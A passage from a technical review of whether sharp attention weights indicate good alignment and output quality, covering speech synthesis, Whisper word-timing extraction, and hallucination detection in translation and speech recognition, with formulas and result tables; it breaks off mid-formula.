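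A high score can accompany bad speech even in a model with only one set of attention weights. Lakshminarayana, Dittmar and colleagues used the same formula, which they call a sharpness score, to judge whether Tacotron 2 had learned to align text with speech from very little data (*Low-Resource Text-to-Speech Using Specific Data and Noise Augmentation*, 2023). They also had listeners rate the speech and used a speech recogniser to count wrong words in synthesised nonsense sentences.

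In these experiments, the confidence score tracked learning well. A model trained on two hours of randomly chosen recordings produced unintelligible speech, and its attention stayed flat. Another model was trained on the shortest recordings, also totalling two hours, plus copies with added noise. Its attention became sharper than that of a model trained on 23.5 hours, and the two sounded about equally good, with ratings of 3.98 and 3.97 and word error rates of 19.6% and 18.5%.

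The exception is a model trained on the random two hours plus noisy copies. Lakshminarayana and colleagues concluded from its sharpness score that it had also learned a good alignment, but listeners rated it only 2.17 and its word error rate was 76.5%. A model trained on the short recordings without noise did much better, with a rating of 3.02 and an error rate of 38.2%.

### Measuring attention near the diagonal

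Chen, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *MultiSpeech*, measured the diagonal directly. Their diagonal attention rate is the share of attention that falls in a band around it:

r = (1/S) Σₜ Σₛ aₛₜ, with s running from kt − b to kt + b

Here aₛₜ is the attention weight that frame s gives to phoneme t, S and T are the numbers of frames and phonemes, k = S/T is the average number of frames per phoneme, and b sets the width of the band. In the "cat" example, k is 2. With b = 1, the band covers frames 1 to 3 for "k", 3 to 5 for "a", and 5 and 6 for "t". The head in the table gets 0.78 and the stuck head gets 0.49, so the head in the table now correctly ranks higher.

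This measure has the opposite weakness, since a head can spread its attention over the whole band and still score 1. It also assumes that the speaker keeps a steady pace, so a long pause can push a correct alignment out of the band. Chen, Tan and colleagues allowed for this by setting b to 50 frames, or about 0.6 seconds either side. The band is then so wide that the score is a weak test on short recordings. A head stuck on the middle phoneme would score about 0.63 on a two-second recording and 0.13 on a ten-second one.

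They added −r to the training loss, with a small weight, to reward attention near the diagonal. During synthesis, they also limited attention to a moving window of six phonemes. Two other changes addressed reasons why a transformer may fail to learn the alignment. One rescaled the phoneme vectors to keep them from drowning out information about position. The other narrowed the channel that carries the previous frame into the decoder, because neighbouring frames are so similar that the decoder can copy the last one and ignore the text. The table shows the effect of removing each change from a system trained on 108 speakers.

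| System | Diagonal attention rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.694 | 3.65 |
| Without diagonal reward and window | 0.502 | 3.59 |
| Without narrow channel | 0.658 | 3.36 |
| Without rescaling | 0.637 | 3.08 |
| Without all three | 0.366 | 2.64 |

The full system has the best alignment and the best speech, and the system without any of the changes has the worst of both. But removing the diagonal reward and window lowered the alignment score more than removing either of the other changes did, and lowered the speech rating least, by less than the margin of error. As with the entropy penalties in translation, the alignment score is a weaker guide to quality once training rewards it.

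A synthesiser can also skip words even when almost all of its attention is near the diagonal. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *LRSpeech*, developed a synthesiser for languages with few recordings. At one stage of training, an average of 97.85% of its attention was near the diagonal, but it still skipped words. In one example, it skipped the "in" of "in australia", which had received little attention from any frame.

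To catch such cases, Xu and colleagues found the largest weight that each word received from any frame. They call the lowest of these values in the sentence the word coverage ratio. One skipped word determines this ratio, though it hardly affects the focus rate. If each phoneme in "cat" counts as a word, the head in the table scores 0.7 and the stuck head 0.05. Xu and colleagues used this ratio and a diagonal measure to discard bad synthetic speech, then trained a final model on the rest. Intelligibility rose from 96.70% to 98.08%, though they did not test how much of the gain came from the filtering.

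### Alignment heads in speech language models

Many newer synthesisers are language models that predict speech tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound. As in translation with language models, self-attention has to link the input to the output. These models have hundreds of heads, and most don't follow the text, so picking the sharpest one is riskier than it was with the 12 heads of FastSpeech's teacher model.

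Hankun Wang, Chenpeng Du and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Constrained Inference for Robust Decoder-Only Text-to-Speech*, therefore scored sharpness and alignment separately, with lower scores being better. The sharpness score is the entropy of a head's attention to the text. For the alignment score, they compute the average text position that each speech token attends to and find the left-to-right path closest to these positions. The score is higher if the positions stray from the path, or if the path differs from timings produced by a conventional aligner. A stuck head would have low entropy but a high alignment score. In four versions of the synthesiser VALL-E, with 108 to 432 heads each, only one to four heads per model had a low combined score.

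During synthesis, stopping these heads from attending far from the previous token's place in the text reduced word errors by 13% to 21%, depending on the model. In one model, the error rate fell from 4.78% to 4.14%. Applying the same limit to every head in the layer reduced it only to 4.76%, so it matters which heads are limited.

*Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Rongxiang Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit only after detecting an error. The method divides the text into equal bins and counts how many steps an alignment head spends on each one. If the head moves past a bin much too soon, the voice has probably skipped words. If it stays far too long, the voice is probably saying things that are not in the text. The system then retries from where the problem began, with the limit in place.

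They tested this on Qwen3-TTS-0.6B with texts of more than 1,500 words, generating each one ten times. The average word error rate of the worst attempts fell from 35.2% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% when the limit was always on. The method helped much less with the longest texts on another model, VoxCPM2, where the worst-attempt error rate fell from 35.0% to 32.3%. The detector uses where the head's largest weight falls and for how long, but not the size of that weight, which is all the focus rate measures.

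### Training on an alignment score

ShiMing Wang, ZhiHao Du and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*, combined sharpness and order in one number, the optimal alignment score. It uses the path through the attention matrix that collects the most weight, where each speech token must stay on the same text token as the one before or move forward by one. A standard algorithm finds this path by working through the speech tokens in order:

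dᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ + max(dᵢ₋₁,ⱼ , dᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from speech token i to text token j, and dᵢⱼ is the largest total weight of any path ending at (i, j). The score is the total weight on the best path divided by the total weight from all speech tokens to the text.

This penalises heads that jump around, but a stuck head still scores well because the path can start on any text token and doesn't have to move. In the "cat" example, the head in the table scores 0.70 and the stuck head 0.90, the same as their focus rates.

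The score did relate to errors in practice. ShiMing Wang and colleagues synthesised 400 difficult Mandarin sentences with a model called CosyVoice2 and averaged the five highest head scores for each sentence. They report a correlation of 0.638 between this average and the word error rate. They presumably left out a minus sign, since a positive correlation would mean that better alignment goes with more errors, yet they treat a high score as good and train the model to raise it. A linear correlation of this strength would account for about 41% of the variation in error rates.

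They then assigned 14 heads in two layers to alignment and trained them to put more weight on the best path. On the difficult sentences, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 11.5%. When the heads were assigned without the extra training, the rate was 13.9%, so the gain came from training on the score. In an online appendix, ShiMing Wang and colleagues show that most of the maps became more focused and continuous, but some heads produced straight lines, which they count as alignment failures. They attribute these to redundancy among the assigned heads. The loss may also be responsible, because it does not penalize a head that puts all its weight on one text token.

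Their other method resembles FastSpeech. They took the best path from the highest-scoring head of a trained model and used that path to teach a new model which text token it was speaking and how far through the text it was. The error rate on the difficult sentences fell to 10.0%. Marking each text token only once, usually away from its boundaries, worked better than labelling every speech token, probably because the extracted boundaries were imprecise.

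### Sharp heads that lose their place

Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, use a score that a stuck head cannot satisfy. They consider every path that visits all the text tokens from left to right, multiply the attention weights along each path, and add up the products:

L_CTC = −(1/L) log Σ_π Πₜ aₜ,π₍ₜ₎

L is the number of text tokens, and π(t) is the text token that path π assigns to speech token t. A lower score is better. The full method also lets a speech token belong to no text token. Without that option, the head in the "cat" table scores 0.38 and the stuck head scores 2.10. The stuck head scores worse because every valid path must pass through "a" and "t", where it puts little weight.

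Zhou and colleagues found that only three of the 336 heads in their model scored below the chosen threshold of 2. They used two methods to train these heads to score lower. One added the score to ordinary training on recordings. The other added it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two outputs more probable, and applied it only to the better output. The table shows results on 706 English sentences, with entropy and path scores measured while the models generated their own speech.

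| Model | Entropy of alignment heads | Path score | Sentences flagged for content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | 2.67 | 29.8% |
| Path score in ordinary training | 0.08 | 2.12 | 28.6% |
| Preference training alone | 0.84 | 1.70 | 15.0% |
| Path score in preference training | 0.48 | 1.13 | 11.3% |

Adding the path score to preference training reduced errors, but in ordinary training it made attention extremely sharp with almost no benefit. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting model "confidently misaligned". Errors correlate much more closely with the path score than with entropy. This is partly because a model that skips words in a sentence usually gets a poor path score for it, so the score may detect errors rather than explain them.

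The automatic detector finds about 95% of real errors, but only about half of the sentences it flags contain one, so the error percentages are too high. The ranking of the models still seems sound. In a blind check of 53 clips per model, people found errors in 24 clips from the original model, 10 after preference training alone, and 5 after preference training that included the path score.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient, though their own results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. Preference training alone halved the flagged errors while lowering entropy only from 1.01 to 0.84. When they fed both models the same recordings, the entropies were 0.94 and 0.93 and the attention maps were nearly identical, so measuring sharpness on recordings would not have shown the improvement.

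Treating sharp attention as reliable can also cause errors. Hankun Wang's method sets the width of each head's window from its entropy, so sharper heads get narrower windows. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to a very sharp model that had undergone both kinds of path training, flagged errors rose from 15.6% to 61.9%. With a wide window, the rate fell back to 17.4%. This recovery suggests that the narrow window caused most of the added errors by preventing misaligned heads from returning to the correct position, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to excessive sharpness itself.

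## Finding word timings in Whisper's attention heads

OpenAI trained its Whisper model to turn speech into text, not to record when each word was spoken. Video editors and subtitlers need those times too. Yeh and colleagues looked for them in the cross-attention of Whisper medium, which has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 decoder layers.

The timings have to be precise to be useful. In *FuseAlign*, Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out that when someone edits a recording by editing its transcript, an error of tens of milliseconds can clip a consonant, and an error of a few hundred can move the cut into the next word. Earlier tests of Whisper's timings typically allowed errors of 200 ms or more, while Yeh and colleagues allowed between 20 and 100 ms.

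### From transcript to timings

Whisper first transcribes the recording into its usual tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Yeh and colleagues then split the transcript into characters, which takes "She had your dark suit" from 5 tokens to 22, counting spaces. They feed these characters to the decoder one by one, ignore its predictions and record its attention. Each head's attention forms a matrix with one row per character and one column per 20 ms frame of sound.

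For each recording, they score every head by the sum of its row and column norms, as described earlier, and average the matrices of the ten highest-scoring heads.

To turn the average into timings, they use dynamic time warping, which finds the best path from the first character and frame to the last. At each step the path moves to the next frame, the next character or both, so it can never go back. As in the search behind the optimal alignment score, the best path is the one that collects the highest total. Passing through character i at frame j adds

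r(i, j) = Ā(i, j) / ‖Ā(·, j)‖

where Ā is the averaged matrix and Ā(·, j) is its column for frame j. Because of the division, only the relative weights within a frame matter, so a frame that gets 0.03 from one character and 0.01 from another counts as much as one that gets 0.3 and 0.1. A word ends where the path leaves its last character.

### Ten heads, one head and all heads

Yeh and colleagues count a predicted word ending as correct if Whisper got the word right and the ending is within a set tolerance of the true one. F1 is twice the number of correct endings divided by the total number of predicted and true endings, as a percentage. Suppose Whisper transcribes the five-word sentence above with "dock" for "dark", and places the other four endings 20, 30, 80 and 30 ms from the true ones. With a tolerance of 50 ms, three endings are correct and F1 is 2 × 3/(5 + 5) = 60%. With a tolerance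 of 100 ms, all four are correct and F1 is 80%.

The most reliable results are for TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences in which people marked the word boundaries by hand. The reference timings for AMI, a set of recorded meetings, came from an automatic aligner. TIMIT is a narrow test, though, because it consists of 630 American speakers each reading ten short sentences in a recording booth. The table gives F1 at 50 ms and how often the selected heads included the "oracle head", the head that best matched the reference timings for that recording when Yeh and colleagues checked all 384.

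| Heads averaged | F1 on TIMIT | F1 on AMI | Oracle head included, TIMIT | Oracle head included, AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring head alone | 35.2 | 43.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5 | 78.2 | 62.8 | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Top 10 | 80.7 | 61.9 | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| Top 20 | 75.0 | 58.6 | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| All 384 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle head alone | 90.7 | 75.2 | 100% | 100% |

Whisper does contain accurate timings. Its oracle heads nearly match the Montreal Forced Aligner, which scored 91.0 on TIMIT. In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) describe their program as the most widely used forced aligner. Forced aligners use an acoustic model and a pronunciation dictionary to fit a known transcript to a recording, whereas Whisper had to work from its own transcript.

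Sharpness is a good way to find a group of useful heads. Averaging the ten sharpest heads scores nearly twice as high as using all heads, and beats the fixed set of heads that Whisper's own software uses, which scored 41.2 with word pieces.

The head with the highest score was never the best aligner on either dataset. A head picked at random would be the best in about one of every 384 recordings. On TIMIT, the top head did worse than the average of all the heads, most of which are useless for alignment. Someone who followed the FastSpeech method of keeping only the sharpest head would have got poor timings, even though other heads in the model give very good ones.

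The way Yeh and colleagues score heads may explain this result, though they do not explain it themselves. Suppose each letter lasts four frames, and one head spreads its attention evenly over exactly the right four. Each letter then adds 0.5 to the row norms and 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the column norms, or 1.5 in total. Another head puts all its attention for each letter on a single frame, a different one each time. It gets 1 + 1 = 2 per letter, even if every frame is wrong. A head that is consistently early or late, or that marks something other than the letters, can therefore get the highest score. Yeh and colleagues saw several heads whose attention looked like an alignment but did not match the word boundaries.

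The path score that Zhou and colleagues use in speech synthesis takes order into account, so it would rule out heads that jump around the recording. But a head that moves steadily from left to right could still score well even if it were always 100 ms late.

The table also shows that going from ten heads to twenty makes the group more likely to include the oracle head but lowers F1, because more heads that don't align enter the average. On AMI, five heads did slightly better than ten. The scoring formula needs no labels, but finding the right number of heads takes some recordings with known timings.

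### Which measure of sharpness to use

Yeh and colleagues also tried other ways to select the ten heads on TIMIT. Row norms alone gave an F1 of 80.5, column norms alone 80.2, and row entropy 80.1, compared with 80.7 for the combined score. They report no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be chance, so any of these measures would work.

The Whisper experiments did not test selecting heads by their largest attention weight, which head confidence uses. This would probably select similar heads, since a row's largest weight and its norm are closely related. The results are therefore good but indirect evidence about head confidence.

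Coverage scored 42.2, no better than averaging all the heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the recording covers every frame, so it can score well on coverage without aligning anything. When Kim, Besacier and colleagues pruned cross-attention heads in a translation model, coverage was the best of the three low-compute scores they tried. That experiment measured which heads the model needs, so coverage can be useful for pruning but useless for finding word timings.

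### Why characters give sharper attention

A word piece that covers a whole word has to attend to all the sound in that word. Yeh and colleagues add that the representations of large pieces contain more information about the surrounding words, which blurs their attention further. A character corresponds to only a few frames of audio. Whisper can process text split into characters, although OpenAI did not train it to write one character at a time.

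Switching from word pieces to characters raised the oracle heads' F1 from 76.0 to 90.4 on TIMIT and from 67.1 to 75.2 on AMI. Most of the gain on TIMIT disappeared at a tolerance of 100 ms, where F1 was 93.4 with word pieces and 96.3 with characters. The word-piece timings were already roughly right, and characters mainly made the boundaries more precise.

Smaller tokens also raise head confidence for a reason unrelated to accuracy. In the earlier example of a head that attends evenly to all 20 frames of a word, the largest weight was 0.05. If the word is split into four letters of five frames each, a head that attends evenly to each letter's frames has a largest weight of 0.2. Confidence quadruples, but the head locates the word no more accurately. Confidence scores from models with different tokens are therefore not comparable, even on the same recordings.

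Using characters instead of word pieces does not always improve word timings. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, timed words in Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous conversations. For Whisper large-v3, switching to characters put more boundaries within 50 ms of their true positions (75.2% instead of 69.1%) but also raised the average error from 49 to 57 ms. Most boundaries evidently became more precise, while a few became much less accurate. For Voxtral, a speech language model that uses self-attention to link text to sound, switching to characters lowered the share within 50 ms from 65.5% to 46.0% and raised the average error from 52 to 129 ms.

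A few large errors might also explain why the method did less well in a test by IBM. Yeh and colleagues had found it clearly better than CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned for word timing, on TIMIT (83.3 against 74.0) and about equal on AMI. Kons, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Word Timestamps and Speaker Attribution with a Non-Autoregressive LLM*, instead measured the average error in word endings. On eight English test sets, it was 77.9 ms for the method of Yeh and colleagues and 53.7 ms for CrisperWhisper. IBM's own system, trained on 81,000 hours of speech with word timings, averaged 25.8 ms.

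The two measures can rank systems differently. If nine endings are 20 ms off and a tenth is 600 ms off, 90% are within 50 ms but the average error is 78 ms. If all ten are 60 ms off, the average error is only 60 ms but none is within 50 ms. Kons and colleagues do not report how many endings fell within 50 ms, so this explanation is a guess. Their result does show that the method's lead over CrisperWhisper depends on the measure used.

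### Why the best head changes from one recording to the next

Yeh and colleagues select heads separately for each recording because they found no small set that always aligns well, especially with characters. Their TIMIT results make this less clear. The best head was one of the same 20 in 95% of recordings with characters and 72% with word pieces, while the 20 highest-scoring heads in each recording included the best one only 83% of the time. This comparison favors the fixed set, because Yeh and colleagues chose it after seeing which heads were best, but 20 out of 384 heads is a fairly small set.

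They do not say why the best head changes. Luck may be part of the reason. TIMIT sentences average about nine words. If ten heads each placed 80% of endings correctly and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would get about 97% right on a nine-word sentence, and which head was best would vary from sentence to sentence. Real heads work from the same sound and probably make many of the same errors, so the effect must be smaller. Still, it means the oracle score of about 90 overstates how well any one head aligns. But luck cannot explain why the highest-scoring head fails, because if it were one of several good heads, it would sometimes come first.

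Results with fixed heads fit this account, since a single head loses its advantage over a group when the choice must be made in advance. Zeyer and colleagues ranked the heads of Whisper base by their accuracy on TIMIT sentences and then tested them on Buckeye. The best single head had an average error of 95 ms, compared with 79 ms for an average of the best eight. The set built into Whisper's software, which they found to include some nearly useless heads, had an average error of 85 ms.

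It is still unclear whether choosing heads for each recording is better than using a fixed set. Yeh and colleagues conclude that it is, but they compare their own selection using characters with fixed sets using word pieces, so some or all of the improvement could come from the characters.

### Other recognisers

The method also worked well on Whisper large-v2. Selecting heads by their norms and using characters gave an F1 of 78.9, while averaging over the upper half of the decoder layers and using word pieces gave 58.4. For Whisper medium, the two scores were 80.7 and 64.0.

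The method worked much less well on Canary-1B, a recogniser from a different family, where the scores were 35.4 and 32.7. Characters make less difference there because Canary's word pieces are already small. Yeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to Canary's frames, which last 80 ms instead of 20. Rounding a boundary to the nearest frame edge can cause an error of up to 40 ms, which uses up most of the 50 ms tolerance. With a tolerance of 100 ms, the oracle heads' F1 rose from 63.8 to 84.1.

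Canary's long frames can't be the whole explanation, because its oracle heads have the same frames and still scored 63.8, 28 points more than the selected heads. In Whisper medium the gap was only 10 points. Sharpness seems to be a worse guide to the aligning heads in Canary than in Whisper medium, or averaging does more harm in Canary.

In another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, one head may be enough. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, developed a way to restore the "uh" and "um" that the model tends to leave out, which requires finding the sound between two words. To combine the model's 448 heads, Kim gave each a share π and chose the shares that maximise

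Σₙ log Σᵢ πᵢ Mₙᵢ

where Mₙᵢ is the fraction of head i's attention to the sound that falls within word n, when the model writes the word's first token. One head got a share of 0.91, and only three others got more than 0.001.

This result is strong evidence that one head in Qwen3-ASR is reliable across recordings, but not that the other heads fail to align words with sounds. If one head put 0.8 of its attention on the right sound for every word and another put 0.7, the formula would give the first a share of 1 and the second a share of 0. Kim found the head using words with known timings, so the result doesn't show that its sharpness would have identified it.

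### Sharpening attention that is in the wrong place

In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), the developers of CrisperWhisper, tested the effect of sharpening attention alone. They raised Whisper medium's attention weights to the third power and rescaled them to sum to 1, which turns weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Head confidence rises, but the largest weight stays on the same frame.

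They tried this on ordinary Whisper and on a version whose attention they had trained with known word timings. The table shows the average error in word boundaries on TIMIT and on FluencyBank, a collection of speech with many repetitions and broken-off words.

| Model | TIMIT | TIMIT, sharpened | FluencyBank | FluencyBank, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Whisper | 203 ms | 197 ms | 568 ms | 944 ms |
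| Trained attention | 49 ms | 36 ms | 141 ms | 102 ms |

Sharpening helped when the attention was already in about the right place. On FluencyBank, ordinary Whisper's attention was often in the wrong place, and concentrating it there made the timing errors much larger. The error figures for ordinary Whisper probably understate how accurate it can be, since Zeyer and colleagues got an average error of 51 ms on TIMIT from the smaller Whisper base with well-chosen heads. The comparison with and without sharpening is still informative, because Wagner and colleagues changed nothing else in the procedure.

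They chose the ten heads whose attention best matched the known timings on TIMIT, and trained the average of the ten to match a target that was 1 throughout the word and 0 elsewhere. An average that fitted this target perfectly would be spread evenly over the whole word, so their training did not reward the sharpest possible attention either.

Training each head separately to match the target gave larger errors (45 ms on TIMIT and 119 ms on FluencyBank after sharpening) than training the average of the heads. Wagner and colleagues think that training the average lets each head specialise in a different part of the sound. If so, a head could contribute to an accurate timing without being a good aligner by itself, and scores computed for each head separately would not show that contribution.

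## Using attention to flag bad translations and answers

People who rely on a machine translation or a transcript usually have no correct version to compare it with. If attention were sharper when the output was good, a program could use the attention weights alone to flag doubtful sentences. This is a harder use of sharpness than choosing a head, because the model and its heads stay the same and only changes in sharpness from one sentence to the next can separate good output from bad.

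### A confidence score for translations

Rikters and Fishel built such a score for recurrent translation models. It combines the coverage penalty described earlier with two "absentmindedness" penalties for scattered attention. One measures how widely each output word spreads its attention over the J source tokens:

AP_out = (1/J) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

The other measures how widely the attention to each source token is spread over the output words, after dividing each weight by cⱼ, the total attention that source token j receives:

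AP_in = (1/J) Σⱼ Σᵢ bᵢⱼ log bᵢⱼ, with bᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ / cⱼ

The confidence score is the sum of the three terms, and its best possible value is 0. The printed formulas have a minus sign in front of both absentmindedness penalties, which would reward scattered attention. The scores in the paper are negative, so the minus signs are probably a mistake.

The mistranslated report about traffic accidents has a total score of −5.85, and the good translation beside it scores −2.02. Coverage accounts for only 0.80 of the difference, so most of it comes from sharpness. Length also affects the score, because entropy can rise higher in a longer sentence and the bad example is about twice as long.

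Rikters and Fishel had two systems translate 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian, and native Latvian speakers rated the results. For pairs of translations that people rated differently, they compared the score with the human ratings using Kendall's τ, the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. It was 0.086 from English to Latvian and −0.153 from Latvian to English, which means the score picked the translation people rated higher in about 54% and 42% of pairs, respectively. With at most 200 pairs, the 54% could easily be chance. AP_out, the part of the score most like head confidence, had the highest correlation in one direction (0.123) and the lowest in the other (−0.200).

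Rikters and Fishel suggest that the score is too low for translations that are good but not literal. In their example, people gave a high rating to a low-scoring translation of a sentence about a young chef found dead in the stairwell of a mall. But the translation leaves out his job, the stairwell and the mall, so the low score may have been partly right.

They also used the score to filter training data made by back-translation, in which developers translate text from the target language into the source language and train on the resulting pairs. Keeping only the better-scoring half of these pairs raised BLEU from 13.8 to 14.8 for Latvian to English but lowered it from 13.5 to 12.8 for English to Latvian. Back-translations for a Latvian-to-English model are normally made from English into Latvian. If these were too, filtering helped when the back-translations were in the direction where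 the score had agreed slightly with human judges, and hurt when they were in the direction where it had disagreed.

Comparing two models by this score is riskier. Rikters and Fishel used it to choose between the translations of two systems. When the systems were about equally good, at 13.7 and 13.8 BLEU, the selected translations scored 14.8. When the systems scored 26.1 and 30.5, the selected translations scored only 27.1, because the weaker system was often more confident.

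### An untranslated sentence with near-perfect attention

Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, reported a clearer failure. A system asked to translate the headline "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian repeated it word for word instead. Each output word attended almost entirely to the identical source word. On a percentage scale, coverage scored 100%, both absentmindedness penalties scored about 99%, and overall confidence was 95.44%.

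This attention was correct as an alignment, since every copied word came from the word the model attended to when writing it. The mistake was in the words the model wrote, which attention weights do not record. In a real translation, a model could likewise attend to "left" in "the man has left" but translate it with the French word for the direction.

Rikters notes that untranslated sentences consistently misled people who sorted translations by confidence. He therefore subtracted a penalty for overlap with the source:

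OP = (0.8 + 0.01 L)(5S − 2)(0.7 + S) tan S

Here L is the length of the translation, and S is its similarity to the source, from 0 to 1, based on the longest stretch they share. The formula applies once S reaches 0.3, but it gives a small bonus instead of a penalty until S reaches 0.4. The penalty is about 7.1 for the nine-word headline, whose confidence fell to 25.02%, and only about 1.2 for "Paldies Barack Obama", a correct translation of "Thanks Barack Obama".

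In another example, one system copied nearly a whole English sentence while a second attempted a Latvian translation. The new score gave the copy 28.6% and the attempt 53.1%, whereas the old score would have given the copy close to 100%. The improvement came from comparing each output with its source sentence, not from a better use of attention.

### Attention compared with output probabilities

Translation models produce another signal as a by-product, the probability they give to each word they write. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared this signal with attention entropy in transformers. Professional translators rated machine translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100, and the comparison used 1,000 sentences for each of six language pairs. The table shows how each signal correlated with these ratings. A positive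 figure for attention means that lower entropy went with better translation.

| Languages | Attention entropy, all heads | Attention entropy, best head | Output probability | Output probability with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala → English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Nepali → English | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Estonian → English | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Romanian → English | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
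| English → German | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| English → Chinese | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Sharper attention correlated with better translation, but output probability predicted quality better for every language pair. The last column shows the probability averaged over 30 runs, each with randomly chosen neurons switched off, which makes the model less overconfident. All the measures predicted quality poorly for German, where most translations were good and the ratings varied little.

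The best single head nearly matched output probability for Romanian. But finding that head requires human ratings, which removes the method's main attraction. Fomicheva and colleagues add that words in two languages do not correspond one to one, so a good translation can need diffuse attention.

### When sharp attention is a warning sign

For the worst translations, the relationship reverses. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to detect hallucinations, translations whose content is detached from the source. They average the cross-attention weights of the last decoder layer over all heads and output words, which gives the share of attention πⱼ that each of the n source tokens received. One of their scores is the distance from an even spread:

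½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

A high score is a warning sign, because hallucinating models often put most of their attention on a few irrelevant tokens such as punctuation. In the four-head example, the full-stop head scores 0.70. The word head is just as sharp but scores 0.18, because its attention moves from word to word and so covers the sentence.

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) measured how concentrated attention was at each output word in German-to-English translations that people had checked. Attention was more concentrated in 324 hallucinated translations than in 2,882 correct ones, with average scores of 0.296 and 0.249. It also moved less from one word to the next (0.082 against 0.124). Their background section describes low concentration as the sign of hallucination, the opposite of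 what they found.

Position in the sentence may explain part of the difference in concentration. The measure is the average distance that attention would have to move along the sentence to become even. If positions run from 0 to 1, a head fixed on the last token scores 0.5, while an equally sharp head that moves steadily through the sentence averages about 0.33. The measure therefore makes attention stuck on a final full stop look more concentrated than it is.

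The best detector used only the position of the largest weight at each step, not the size of the weights. Onyshchuk and colleagues computed the entropy of these positions over the whole translation. In fully detached translations, the largest weight was nearly always on the same position. This measure had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.937 for concentration. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Concentration did much worse on translations that were strongly but not fully detached (0.629) and on those that repeated phrases (0.568).

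Attention concentration also did poorly at predicting whether summaries were faithful to their source. Its balanced accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% to 74% for a trained checker. A model can attend to the right part of a sentence and still misstate the sentence in its summary.

These results are consistent with those of Fomicheva and colleagues, whose ratings covered the full range of quality. Sharp attention can accompany slightly better translations overall and still be typical of the worst failures. A detector that treats all sharp attention as good would miss those failures.

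### Invented words in transcripts

Speech language models can also write fluent text that nobody said. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, looked for signs of this in Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They computed four measures for each head at each step and averaged them over the transcript:

- Audio ratio is the attention to the sound, divided by the attention to the sound plus the attention to the text written so far.
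- Audio consistency is the correlation between a head's attention to the sound at one step and at the next.
- Audio entropy is the entropy of the attention to the sound, after rescaling it to sum to 1.
- Text entropy is the same for the attention to the input text.

Only the two entropies measure sharpness. Consistency is high when attention stays in one place. In one Voxtral head, attention moved steadily through the recording during a correct transcription but returned to the first few frames during a hallucination.

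Waldendorf and colleagues fed these numbers to a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. They trained it on transcripts of 40,000 European Parliament recordings in four languages. An automatic rule labeled each transcript by comparing it with a correct one. In a check against human labels, 98% of the transcripts the rule marked as hallucinations were real ones, but it found only 44% of the real ones. The hallucinations used to train and test the classifier were therefore mainly severe.

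It was right about 97% of the time, but only about 3% of the transcripts counted as hallucinations, so never flagging any would do about as well. The area under the precision-recall curve is more useful. For random guessing, it roughly equals the share of hallucinations in the data. The table compares a classifier that uses the 75 best heads for each measure with the average entropy of the model's output probabilities. The retrained version uses 150 heads per measure.

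| Test | Qwen: attention | Qwen: output entropy | Voxtral: attention | Voxtral: output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament speeches | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Telephone calls | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Speech translation | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Speech translation, retrained | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Attention was clearly the better signal on the kind of speech the classifier was trained on, but not reliably elsewhere. On telephone calls, the Qwen classifier flagged 79% of transcripts, although only 21% contained hallucinations. On speech translation, both classifiers performed close to chance until Waldendorf and colleagues retrained them.

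The signal is spread over many heads. With five heads, no measure did better than the model's output probabilities, and performance levelled off at about 100 heads per measure. A smaller version for Voxtral used 99 inputs, each a single measure taken from a single head, and did better on telephone calls than the larger versions (0.64). Of these inputs, 75 were audio ratios or consistencies and 24 were entropies, which suggests that where the attention went and whether it moved mattered more than how sharp it was.

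### Averaging sharpness over every head

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, make a more direct claim, that diffuse attention signals a wrong answer even without a trained classifier. For each head and token, they compute

1 − Σⱼ αⱼ²

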